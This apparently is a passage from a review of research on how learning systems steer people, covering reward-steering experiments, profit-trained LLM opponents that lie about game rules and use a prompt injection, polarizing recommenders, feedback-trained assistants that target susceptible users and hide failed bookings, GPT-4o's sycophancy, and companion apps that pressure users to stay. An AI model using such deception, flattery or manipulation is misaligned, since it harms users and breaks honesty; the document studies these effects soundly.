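In the two-choice task, the steering became more effective as people gained experience, at least within one session. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that the preference for the target grew through most of the 100 choices. As people favoured the target more, they tried the other option less often, which made its rewards easier to hide. When they did try it, they often found no reward, which made them avoid it even more.

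In rock-paper-scissors, students could tell when a choice stopped working because they saw every loss and both scores. In the steering experiment, people never saw the rewards they missed. Those who chose the two options about equally often collected 28 rewards on average, while the rest collected 24.6, a difference of about 3 cents that is easy to overlook. The steered group averaged about 25 rewards, no more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

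The algorithm often had rewards left over for the other option near the end, and people who were still willing to explore found them. Deliberately trying the other option now and then, even when its record is poor, therefore gives a person some protection against being steered.

People also differ in how easily an agent can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted small networks to people's choices in two-choice and self-control tasks in which an agent controlled the rewards or shapes. They report that 36% of participants resisted the agent's influence, and that these participants had almost no preference between the options beforehand. People's behaviour before the steering began predicted how far it would move them, with an absolute correlation of 0.60. An average of 70% target choices can therefore include some people who barely move and others who choose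 the target almost every time.

The competition tested each person in a single session. It doesn't show whether someone who returned the next day, or who learned how the rewards worked, would be harder to steer.

### Robots that draw out a person's goal

A robot that works beside a person affects what she does next, because it changes the situation she has to respond to. Some earlier robots used this to steer people. They estimated a person's goal and chose actions that would put her in situations where she was likely to do what the designers wanted. Others learned how to influence people from records of past interactions.

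*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that steers people to find out what they want. Someone mixing batter may be making pancakes or muffins, and a robot that only watches has to wait to find out which. This robot instead tries to bring about a critical decision point, a situation in which people with different goals would do different things next.

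The robot starts with a list of possible goals and, for each one, several ways in which a person might pursue it. From these it calculates how likely each next action is under each goal. It then scores a situation *s* by adding up the differences between all pairs of goals:

*M*(*s*) = Σ *D*(*π*ᵢ, *π*ⱼ)

Here *π*ᵢ is the set of probabilities for the person's next action if she has goal *i*, and *D* measures how much two such sets differ. For example, *D* could be half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding probabilities.

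While the batter needs mixing, she would mix it whichever goal she had, so the score is 0. Suppose once the batter is ready, someone making pancakes reaches for a frying pan 90% of the time and for a muffin tin otherwise, while someone making muffins does the reverse. The score is then 0.8. If the robot initially considers both goals equally likely and then sees her reach for the pan, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of pancakes from 50% to 90%. The robot can reach this moment sooner by helping to finish the batter. It plans several steps ahead and balances what it expects to learn against progress on the meal.

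Ghose and colleagues tested this in a kitchen task with up to 30 possible meals, both in simulation and with a physical robot. The robot identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than with the comparison methods. One of those methods focused on gaining information and often led the robot to take actions that didn't suit the person's goal.

They also tested the method in hide-and-seek, where the person does not want the robot to know her plan, unlike the cook, who benefits from being easier to predict. A robot that steered her towards places where her possible routes diverged caught her sooner than one that explored at random or chased her whenever she was in view.

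The method assumes that the person keeps the same goal and acts in one of the ways on the robot's list. A hider who realised what the robot was doing could start towards one corner and then run to another, and the robot would misread her unless its designers had put such feints on the list. It is not yet known how well the robot's influence would last over repeated games with the same person.

### Opponents trained for profit

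Dezfouli and colleagues needed a simulated person because real people are too slow to practise on. When the player is a program, an agent can practise on it directly, as often as the budget allows. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) did this with language-model agents, programs in which a language model acts on someone's behalf, to find out how much money an opponent could learn to extract from them.

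The study used four two-player games, each lasting at most ten turns. In each turn, a player can send a message, make a move or do both.

| Game | How it works | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | The players agree on how to split a sum, or both get nothing. | The sum is 100, and a deal costs each player 30. |
| First-price auction | Each makes one secret bid. The higher bidder wins and pays that bid. | The item is worth 30 to each. |
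| Bilateral trade | A buyer and a seller agree on a price, or no sale takes place. | The item is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40. |
| Shared project | Each secretly pledges money. If the pledges fall short of the target, both get their money back. | The target is 100, and the project is worth 70 to each. |

The opponent was also a language model, and the researchers improved it by changing its written instructions, not its weights. A program wrote variations of the instructions, played several games with each and kept those that earned the highest average profit. It then varied those and repeated the process. The researchers did not specify which tactics to look for, and no judge rated the conversations.

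The table shows average results in ultimatum bargaining over 20 games for each condition. The last column is explained below.

| Target model | Opponent before search | Opponent after search | Target after search | Target with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
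| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

After costs, a deal leaves 40 units to share, so the players began close to an even split. After the search, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 of the 100 units on average, although a deal cost it 30 and it could have refused for free. GPT-5.2 lost more on average than Kimi-K2, even though its opponent made the smallest average profit. These two averages are consistent with GPT-5.2 refusing a deal in 7 of its 20 games and losing about 20 units in each of the other 13. In that case, it would have been harder to trick than the other models, but when a trick worked, it would have lost nearly as much as the weakest models did.

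In the other three games, the opponent also earned more against every model after the search. In all of them except the auction, the targets often ended up worse off than if they had walked away.

According to Wang, Politi and colleagues, the successful opponents relied mainly on the tactics of negotiation, such as urgency, extreme opening offers and made-up constraints. They seldom used the familiar tricks for making a language model ignore its instructions. The published examples only partly support this description:

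- In bargaining, the opponent claimed that a player's profit was 100 minus the share offered, so that a small share was really a large one.
- In the auction, it posed as an official and announced that any bid above 3 would count as zero.
- In the trade game, it claimed that the test penalised haggling and offered 12, then 18, for something that cost the seller 40.
- In the shared project, it warned that the system might lose later pledges and advised the target to pledge 90 or more for a project worth 70 to it.

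Pressure and low offers are part of ordinary bargaining, but these messages contain lies about the rules, and the researchers label the trade example a prompt injection. The examples all exploit a habit of believing official-sounding statements about how the game works, which the search found just by optimizing for profit.

The targets had no memory of earlier games, so the same lie could work on them 20 times. To give them something like experience, the researchers showed each model its worst defeats, had it write a short list of rules for avoiding them and added the rules to its instructions. Every model's average in the bargaining game then rose above zero against the same opponents, but stayed below 10, half of what an even split would bring. In preliminary tests against opponents that searched again for ways around the new rules, the models still did well in most settings, but a minority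 needed further rounds of training.

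## How products that learn from users come to exploit their habits

The opponents in the bargaining study came to lie because the search kept whatever earned the most profit. A product that learns from its users goes through a similar search, but with real people instead of test opponents, and with clicks, ratings or viewing time instead of profit. When the product logs a user's action as a reward, training makes whatever came before that action more common. The user's response to the changed product then becomes new training data.

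This loop can turn a slight habit into a large change in the product. Suppose an assistant comments on people's business plans, and at first half its comments are praise and half are criticism. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the praise and 50% of the criticism. Every week the company trains the assistant to imitate the comments that got a thumbs-up. Each round multiplies the ratio of praise to criticism by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the share of praise rises from 50% to 55% after one week, 86% after ten and 97% after twenty. Users with weak plans now seldom hear about the flaws in their plans. Nobody at the company has to intend this, because the training only selects for comments that users like.

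The users in this example keep the same habits throughout. In a real product, users' habits may change too, and the product may then collect more rewards by changing those habits.

### Recommenders that change their users

A news service that predicts clicks can reduce its errors by steering its users, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's formula showed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning program will learn to do this. A program that only corrects its latest error may never learn to, because the benefit comes later and nothing connects it to the article that caused it. The researchers call such an incentive hidden, but it still exists, and changing the training method can reveal it even if the measure of success stays the same.

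In the researchers' simplest test, a program forecasts two random numbers in every round. Both numbers average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The bad forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and can remove all the error on the first number a round later. If the first number normally varies enough, this reduces the total error. The researchers still count it as a failure, because they want the program to forecast well without making the numbers easier to forecast.

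Programs that learned only from each round's error almost never failed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often failed. A copy that happens to make the bad forecast then gets numbers that are easier to predict, so it scores well and survives.

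Another test showed a cause besides selection between copies. A Q-learning program failed in three of five runs, although it counted only its immediate reward. It usually repeated its previous action, so it credited each action with benefits that the same action had produced a round earlier.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing an article always raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Users therefore changed under any training method. With population-based training, the service became accurate sooner, and its users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred rounds, typically only one type of user remained. Among programs of equal accuracy, population-based training led to more change only when accuracy was above 60%, perhaps because weaker programs could not detect the incentive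 to change users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examined a recommender that plans ahead, which makes its incentive to change what users like easy to see. They define user tampering by comparison with an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect what users like. A recommender exploits user tampering if the same learning process would have produced a different recommendation in that world in at least one situation.

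A simulated recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for each click. A "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users react in the same way to left-wing articles, and centrists don't react.

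Showing this user a right-wing article immediately loses the recommender 0.3 clicks on average. Suppose it also raises her interest in left-wing articles by a tenth, from 40% to 44%. Each left-wing article she sees afterwards then gets 0.04 more clicks on average, so the recommender recovers the loss after eight of them. Polarising her therefore increases total clicks if it happens early in the session, but not near the end.

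Q-learning found this plan. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their side, then showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mostly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users and mostly gave centrists what they already liked. It also used the plan on users whose preferences had not appeared in training.

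The plan brought little extra reward. A crude rule that recommended sources at random for ten rounds, and then recommended only the one with the best record, earned about as much, although its random choices would also have polarised users a little. Even so, the system learned the polarising policy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training.

Because both simulations build in how users react, they show only that a learning program can find and use such a reaction if it exists. Research on real people gives some reason to think it does. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their simulated users on work by Bail and colleagues, who found in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Krueger and colleagues cite a finding that people consider a fake news story more accurate after being exposed to it.

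Neither finding shows that a working recommender has learned to exploit the reaction. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that reinforcement learning has raised engagement in studies of news and social media recommendation, and that Facebook had begun to use it. But neither a rise in engagement nor a fall in prediction errors shows whether the service has changed its users.

A service could remove the incentive by scoring its recommendations against a fixed model of each user's tastes. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if a user became interested in politics for reasons of her own, the service would keep recommending articles based on her old tastes.

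### Assistants trained on simulated ratings

A chat assistant can influence a user in many more ways than a recommender with three sources. Companies have mostly trained assistants on ratings from paid workers, but users' own ratings are free, plentiful and closer to what each person wants. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what an assistant would learn from such ratings if some users gave them unwisely.

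The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model held short conversations with simulated users, which were themselves language models. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up to especially good conversations and a thumbs-down to especially bad ones. A training method designed for such single ratings then made the approved replies more likely, and the next round used the updated model.

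| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | support for the plan | to encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of sight | no mention of the error | to claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | the user trying it and enjoying it | to leave out the harms |
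| A user asks a political question | agreement | to endorse even extreme views |

The original assistant behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except for some in the third row. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

In these first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded harmful replies. The researchers considered this unrealistic for the therapy-style chats, where many people would value honest advice, so they divided the users into a susceptible group, which rewarded encouragement, and a larger group, which rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

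A simple calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose the 2% of users who are susceptible rate harmful replies +1 and appropriate ones −1, and everyone else does the reverse. An assistant that always replies appropriately averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that always replies harmfully averages −0.96. An assistant that can tell the groups apart and gives each the replies it prefers averages 1. The gain of 0.04 is small, but it doesn't lower anyone's ratings, since the other 98% of users never receive the harmful replies.

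The assistant told the groups apart using background information about each user. This was easy in the main experiment because another language model had written descriptions implying that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the targeting also appeared when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so any detail that separates the groups may be enough.

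The researchers also had the assistant write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even though the training had rewarded only the replies. It sometimes misread the user's situation to reach that conclusion.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data had little effect on the harmful replies, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some situations, but in the booking task it led the assistant to discourage people from booking instead of lying about failed bookings. The trained assistants often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

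The same kinds of behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. These are small, old models by the standards of 2026, and the study involved no real users, so it shows what this kind of training can produce but gives little evidence of how often current assistants behave this way. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long. In exploratory runs with up to ten exchanges, harmful behaviour did not increase much, which the researchers attributed to unstable training.

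### Ratings from real users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after finishing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company believed they had probably made the problem worse.

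The ratings were one of several possible causes, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the causes. The case fits the simulated results but doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

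Users' habit of rewarding agreeable answers had helped to shape the model, and it also made the model look good in the trial before release. OpenAI first tested the update on a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

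In its first statement, quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' comments about ChatGPT's flattery and found that many believed it was a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged. These comments are evidence of distrust, but they don't establish why the company made its choices.

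Later reports describe similar trouble in other live products. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers the development of a chat model in commercial use. Its developers trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. These predictions agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality, but the developers concluded that direct training on them was unsafe, for reasons that come down to when and why people press the button:

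- People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so flattery scored well.
- They seldom rated an early question that clarified what they wanted and often rated the final answer, so long answers scored better than useful questions.
- Some uses of the product, such as romantic role-play, had a different balance of good and bad ratings from others, so a predictor could score well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.

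The developers now use the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. Han and colleagues went further in 2025 by training on such predictions, according to a summary in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). They reported an improvement with live users, but also pressure towards gaming the reward, which they had to balance against helpfulness and safety. User ratings evidently contain useful information, since a thumbs-down, as OpenAI noted, usually means that something went wrong.

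Training can produce sycophancy even without user ratings. In an experiment in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), automated judges scored a model's replies against written criteria. When the criteria treated support or courtesy as validating users and avoiding disagreement, training could amplify that preference in the model's own behaviour, though the paper does not claim that every supportive value has this effect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the greater sycophancy of larger models to their being better at inferring what a user already believes.

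Companies have good reasons to adapt their assistants to individuals. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all. A beginner and an expert need different explanations of the same thing, and an assistant that remembers which one is asking saves time for both. But an assistant needs the same kind of information to pick out susceptible users. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

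### Companion apps when users say goodbye

A company that earns money from advertisements or subscriptions has a reason to keep people in a conversation. Chatbot users often say goodbye before they leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of chatbot conversations for these farewells. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in the other two sets. Long conversations were more likely to include a farewell.

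The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people read 200 replies from each app and marked those that used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

| App | Replies with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
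| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Adding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. Both figures come from the apps' replies to a simulated user in new conversations, so the rate could be higher or lower for people who have used an app for months.

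To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five replies taken from the audit. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

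| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| a hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| a demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| a complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
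| a plea that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, though not because people were enjoying themselves. The hint kept people by making them curious, while the other replies mostly drew irritated or polite responses. Of 250 people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect doesn't depend on a long relationship.

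The last column matters for the loop because if a manipulative reply drove people away, a company that measured long-term use would eventually learn to avoid it. It might drop the plea and the refusal for this reason, since readers disliked them. The hint kept people longest, yet readers who saw it were no more inclined to quit than those who saw the neutral goodbye, so measuring long-term use might not discourage it.

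The extra time was a minute and a half at most, and it came from paid study participants who had met the companion that day. Regular users may be more attached. De Freitas had found earlier that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Other work by De Freitas found that such companions can relieve loneliness, so a longer conversation isn't always bad for the user, although saying goodbye is a fairly clear sign that she wants to leave.

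The study does not establish where the replies came from. A company could have written them into its instructions. Training that rewarded longer conversations could have favoured them without anyone asking for them, or the models could have picked them up from fiction and role-play in which characters cling to each other. Flourish produced no such replies, which De Freitas and colleagues regard as a sign that a company's aims affect how its app behaves. That is plausible, but one app with a different purpose can't show which of these causes produced the replies in the other five.

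### Matching players to keep them playing

In video games, researchers have made keeping users an algorithm's explicit goal. Online games usually match players of similar skill, on the assumption that people prefer fair contests. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) instead proposed choosing opponents so that as many people as possible keep playing. Several of the researchers worked at the games company Electronic Arts, which supplied data from one of its popular games.

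In that game, the chance that a player would stop for at least a week depended on recent results. It was about 2.6% after two losses and then a win, but 5.1% after three losses. After three wins it was 3.7%, and after two wins and then a loss it was 4.9%. Suppose Ana has lost her last two matches and Ben has won his last two. If they play each other and there is no draw, the risks are

| Result | Risk that Ana stops | Risk that Ben stops | Total |
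|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wins | 2.6% | 4.9% | 7.5% |
| Ben wins | 5.1% | 3.7% | 8.8% |

The total is lower if Ana wins. It averages 8.15% if the two are equally skilled and 7.76% if Ana is good enough to win 80% of the time. An algorithm that minimises the total will therefore tend to match players on losing streaks with weaker opponents and players on winning streaks with stronger ones.

The full method makes this calculation for every possible pair in the waiting pool. For players *i* and *j*, the combined risk is

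*R*(*i*, *j*) = Σ Pr(*o*) × [*c*(*i*, *o*) + *c*(*j*, *o*)]

where the sum covers a win, a loss and a draw. Pr(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o*, which comes from the players' skill ratings, and *c* is each player's risk of stopping after that outcome. A model trained on past matches estimates *c* from a player's ten latest results, how often the player has been playing and similar facts. A standard algorithm then divides the pool into pairs with the lowest possible total risk.

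Chen and colleagues used 36.9 million matches to build a simulation. They created pools of 100 to 500 players, matched them by different methods and counted how many would play again within eight hours. In pools of 500, the new method kept 261.2 players on average, matching by skill kept 259.2 and matching at random kept 259.7. Across the four larger pool sizes, the new method kept about 0.7% more players than matching by skill. In pools of 100, it kept 51.9 players, while matching by skill kept 52.5.

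The researchers suggest that chance and the smaller choice of opponents may explain the result for pools of 100. Chance is unlikely, because they also report that the difference is statistically significant. The result is also odd because the simulation used one model both to choose the pairs and to decide who stopped playing, which should have favoured the new method in a pool of any size. Real players would not follow the model exactly, so the gain outside the simulation could be smaller than 0.7%.

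Chen and colleagues also estimate that a gain of 0.7% a round would compound to 15% over 20 rounds. This assumes the same gain is available in every round, but each match changes both players' records, and in a two-player game, every win the algorithm arranges for one player is a loss for the other.

Like a patent, a published simulation shows that a company's researchers worked out an idea, but it is not evidence that EA or anyone else used the method in a live game.

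The case for the method is that a fair match doesn't suit everyone. Chen and colleagues contrast a cautious player who wants to protect his rank with one who enjoys difficult opponents. They also prove that if the risk that a player stops playing depends only on the result of the next match, matching by skill is the best method when two players who draw have a lower combined risk than a winner and a loser, and the worst when they have a higher one.

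Ana may well be glad of an easier match, and she would probably not call it exploitation. Ben has more reason to object, because the algorithm has used his winning streak to choose an opponent who will probably beat him. If he believes the game matches players by skill, he will also misjudge how well he is playing. The method works equally well with other goals, such as spending, which Chen and colleagues mention. If the data showed that some players buy better equipment after a defeat, an algorithm meant to increase spending would arrange more defeats for them.

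## Where prediction ends and gaming the objective begins

Ana may be glad of the match that the algorithm found for her and Ben may feel cheated, although one calculation produced both results. People judge such uses of prediction by several different tests, which often disagree. Five cases bring out the disagreements:

- a bluff in poker
- a rock-paper-scissors bot that best-responds to a player's habit
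- a music app's suggestion of a song
- a companion app's reply timed to stop a user leaving
- a game-playing program that reads its opponent's secret instructions

### Five tests

Most players of games would start by calling an action fair if the rules allow it and everyone playing has accepted the rules. A poker player who bluffs misleads an opponent to take her money. This would be fraud in a shop, but it is part of poker because the opponent sat down knowing that the others would bluff and that she could too. A test that considers only how the action affects her can't explain this difference.

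Consent means less in products, where it is often a click on terms that few people read. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, distinguish customisation, which a robot's user sets, from adaptation, which the robot starts by itself. Similarly, a listener chooses calm music when she switches an app to it, but not when the app infers the preference from her habits.

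Because rules can't list every shortcut in advance, it may be better to check whether an action serves the purpose behind the proxy objective. Misleading thumbnails, for example, may break no rule, but they win clicks that a video service's designers never wanted. It is harder to decide whose purpose counts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge supports her interests if her vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if its main aim is to meet an insurer's requirements, even though the agent is doing exactly what its designers wanted.

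Another approach is to distinguish agents that respond to a person from agents that change her. If an agent only responds to a habit, she can end its advantage by dropping that habit. An agent that changes what she believes or likes may also change the judgement she would need to object. But teachers and friends also change people, so changing a person is not enough to count as gaming the objective.

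Other definitions depend on whether the influence is hidden, since people can't resist or agree to influence they don't know about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts often describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. But open pressure can also bypass a person's judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines harmful manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, which could include openly making them feel guilty.

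The remaining test is whether the person ends up worse off. Harm is the main reason people worry about manipulation, and this test allows harmless secrets. But it can't settle the matter in a zero-sum game, because any win leaves the opponent worse off.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on one definition. They identify four elements that a definition might include:

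- Incentive: influencing a person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness: the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: on one proposed definition, she would have been better off overall without the system's action.

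An incentive to manipulate does not establish that a system manipulates, because the system may never learn to act on it. A system may also learn to manipulate in ways that can't be seen from its stated objective. For example, a language model can pick up manipulative dialogue from novels in its training data.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. If someone knows about an influence, they call it persuasion when she agrees to it and coercion when she doesn't. How much has to be hidden is less clear. A user may know that a system is choosing her videos but not how its designers trained it, and even the designers may not understand what it does. Asking her whether she noticed the influence is unreliable, because people tend to answer yes to such questions.

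People also disagree about what counts as harm. Changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations, because people tend to leave defaults alone. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others think bypassing a person's deliberation is harmful in itself.

Intent is the hardest part of a definition of manipulation to apply to a trained system, but a definition without it would count accidents as manipulation. Suppose a companion app is trying out random replies and sends one that makes a user feel guilty and stay. The reply is covert and harmful, and training rewards it, but the app sent it by chance, not because of its effect.

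Including intent means that someone has to establish it. The most basic definition by Ashton, one of the co-authors, requires that the system could have acted differently, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. An investigator could check three of these four conditions for the companion app. The app could have sent a plain goodbye, its log shows whether the user stayed, and a longer conversation scored higher. Foresight is harder to check, because training that favours whatever came before long conversations needn't produce an explicit forecast of what the user will do. Even if the network does contain such a forecast, researchers may not be able to find it.

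Kenton and colleagues take a more behavioural approach, defining agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. To test the app this way, the company could retrain it with users who leave sooner when it clings to them, and see whether it stops clinging. It probably would, but so would almost any system trained to prolong conversations. That result would show that the app clings because of the effect on users, but not that it plans ahead.

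Later work has not resolved whether manipulation requires intent. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation by language models, cites Carroll and colleagues for a definition that requires influence to be strategic and covert, although they leave the role of intent open. They also report that market manipulation must be intentional under United States law but not under United Kingdom law.

The European Union's AI Act refers to techniques that are "purposefully" manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) suggests identifying such techniques by their incentives, intent and covertness, but warns against relying too heavily on covertness. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes ways to attribute intent without looking inside the system, based on the aims of its designers, the product or the user. The law could instead rely on foreseeable harm, as it does in negligence. That would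 suit the companion app, whose makers could foresee the effect of a reply that begs people to stay.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because an authoritative forecast would change the events it was meant to predict. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, this requires only that the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps.

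Suppose a music app displays a song more prominently the more likely it thinks a listener is to play it. If its forecast is *f*, the chance that she plays the song is

*R*(*f*) = 0.2 + 0.6*f*

A forecast of 50% comes true, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The app can reach this forecast by retraining. If it first forecasts 20%, she plays the song 32% of the time. If it then forecasts 32%, she plays it 39% of the time, and the figures keep rising towards 50%.

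Suppose a music app forecasts that a listener will play a song 50% of the time and promotes the song based on that forecast. She then plays it 50% of the time, but without the promotion she would play it only 20% of the time. The app has learned a pattern that accounts for 20 percentage points and has caused the other 30 itself. If it always makes the same forecast, comparing its forecasts with the results can't separate the two. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a predictor as a causal intervention, so the relevant comparison is with what she would have done if the app had acted on a different forecast.

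Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a forecast like the 50% one performatively stable, meaning that it is the best forecast for the data it produces. It may still not have the lowest error. In this example, the expected squared error once the forecast is in use is

0.2 + 0.2*f* − 0.2*f*²

The expected squared error is 0.25 at the stable forecast of 0.5, but 0.20 if the app forecasts either 0 or 1. The app could therefore reduce its error by giving the song either the least prominent place or the most prominent one, because both make the listener more predictable. Ordinary retraining would not find these forecasts, because on data collected under the 0.5 forecast, either one has an error of 0.5 and looks much worse.

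In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence them, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

Grunberg and Modigliani called a forecast private if it can't affect the event it predicts. The rock-paper-scissors bot's forecast is private until both sides have moved, so it can't change the player's choice in that round. It can affect later rounds, because the player sees that she has lost and may try something else.

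### When it pays to change the user

A causal diagram can show whether a system stands to gain from changing someone. Each arrow in the diagram means that one thing affects another. Suppose the music app picks a listener's first song of the day, and its reward is the number of songs she plays:

- choice of song → listener's taste → reward
- choice of song → reward

The lower path represents whether she plays the first song. The upper path represents what the song does to her taste, and so to her later listening. The arrows in both paths need numbers:

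| First song | Chance that she plays it | Later songs she plays | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| familiar ballad | 90% | 4 | 4.9 |
| dance track | 70% | 5 | 5.7 |

The dance track is less welcome at first, but it gives her a taste for music that the app has plenty of, so it is the better choice for the app. If the app played the dance track but her taste stayed as the ballad would have left it, the reward would be only 0.7 + 4 = 4.7. Changing her taste therefore adds one whole song to the reward.

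Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn this comparison into a definition. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its expected reward would differ when that variable alone responded as if the agent had acted differently. Write *U* for the reward, *X* for the user's state and *o* for what the agent observes before acting. Let *X*(*d*) be the state that action *d* would produce, and *U*[*X*(*d*)] the reward if the user were in that state but the agent acted as it actually does. The incentive exists if, for some action *d* and under every optimal policy,

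E(*U*[*X*(*d*)] | *o*) ≠ E(*U* | *o*)

In the example, the left side is 4.7 if *d* is playing the ballad, and the right side is 5.7.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows

action → user's state → reward

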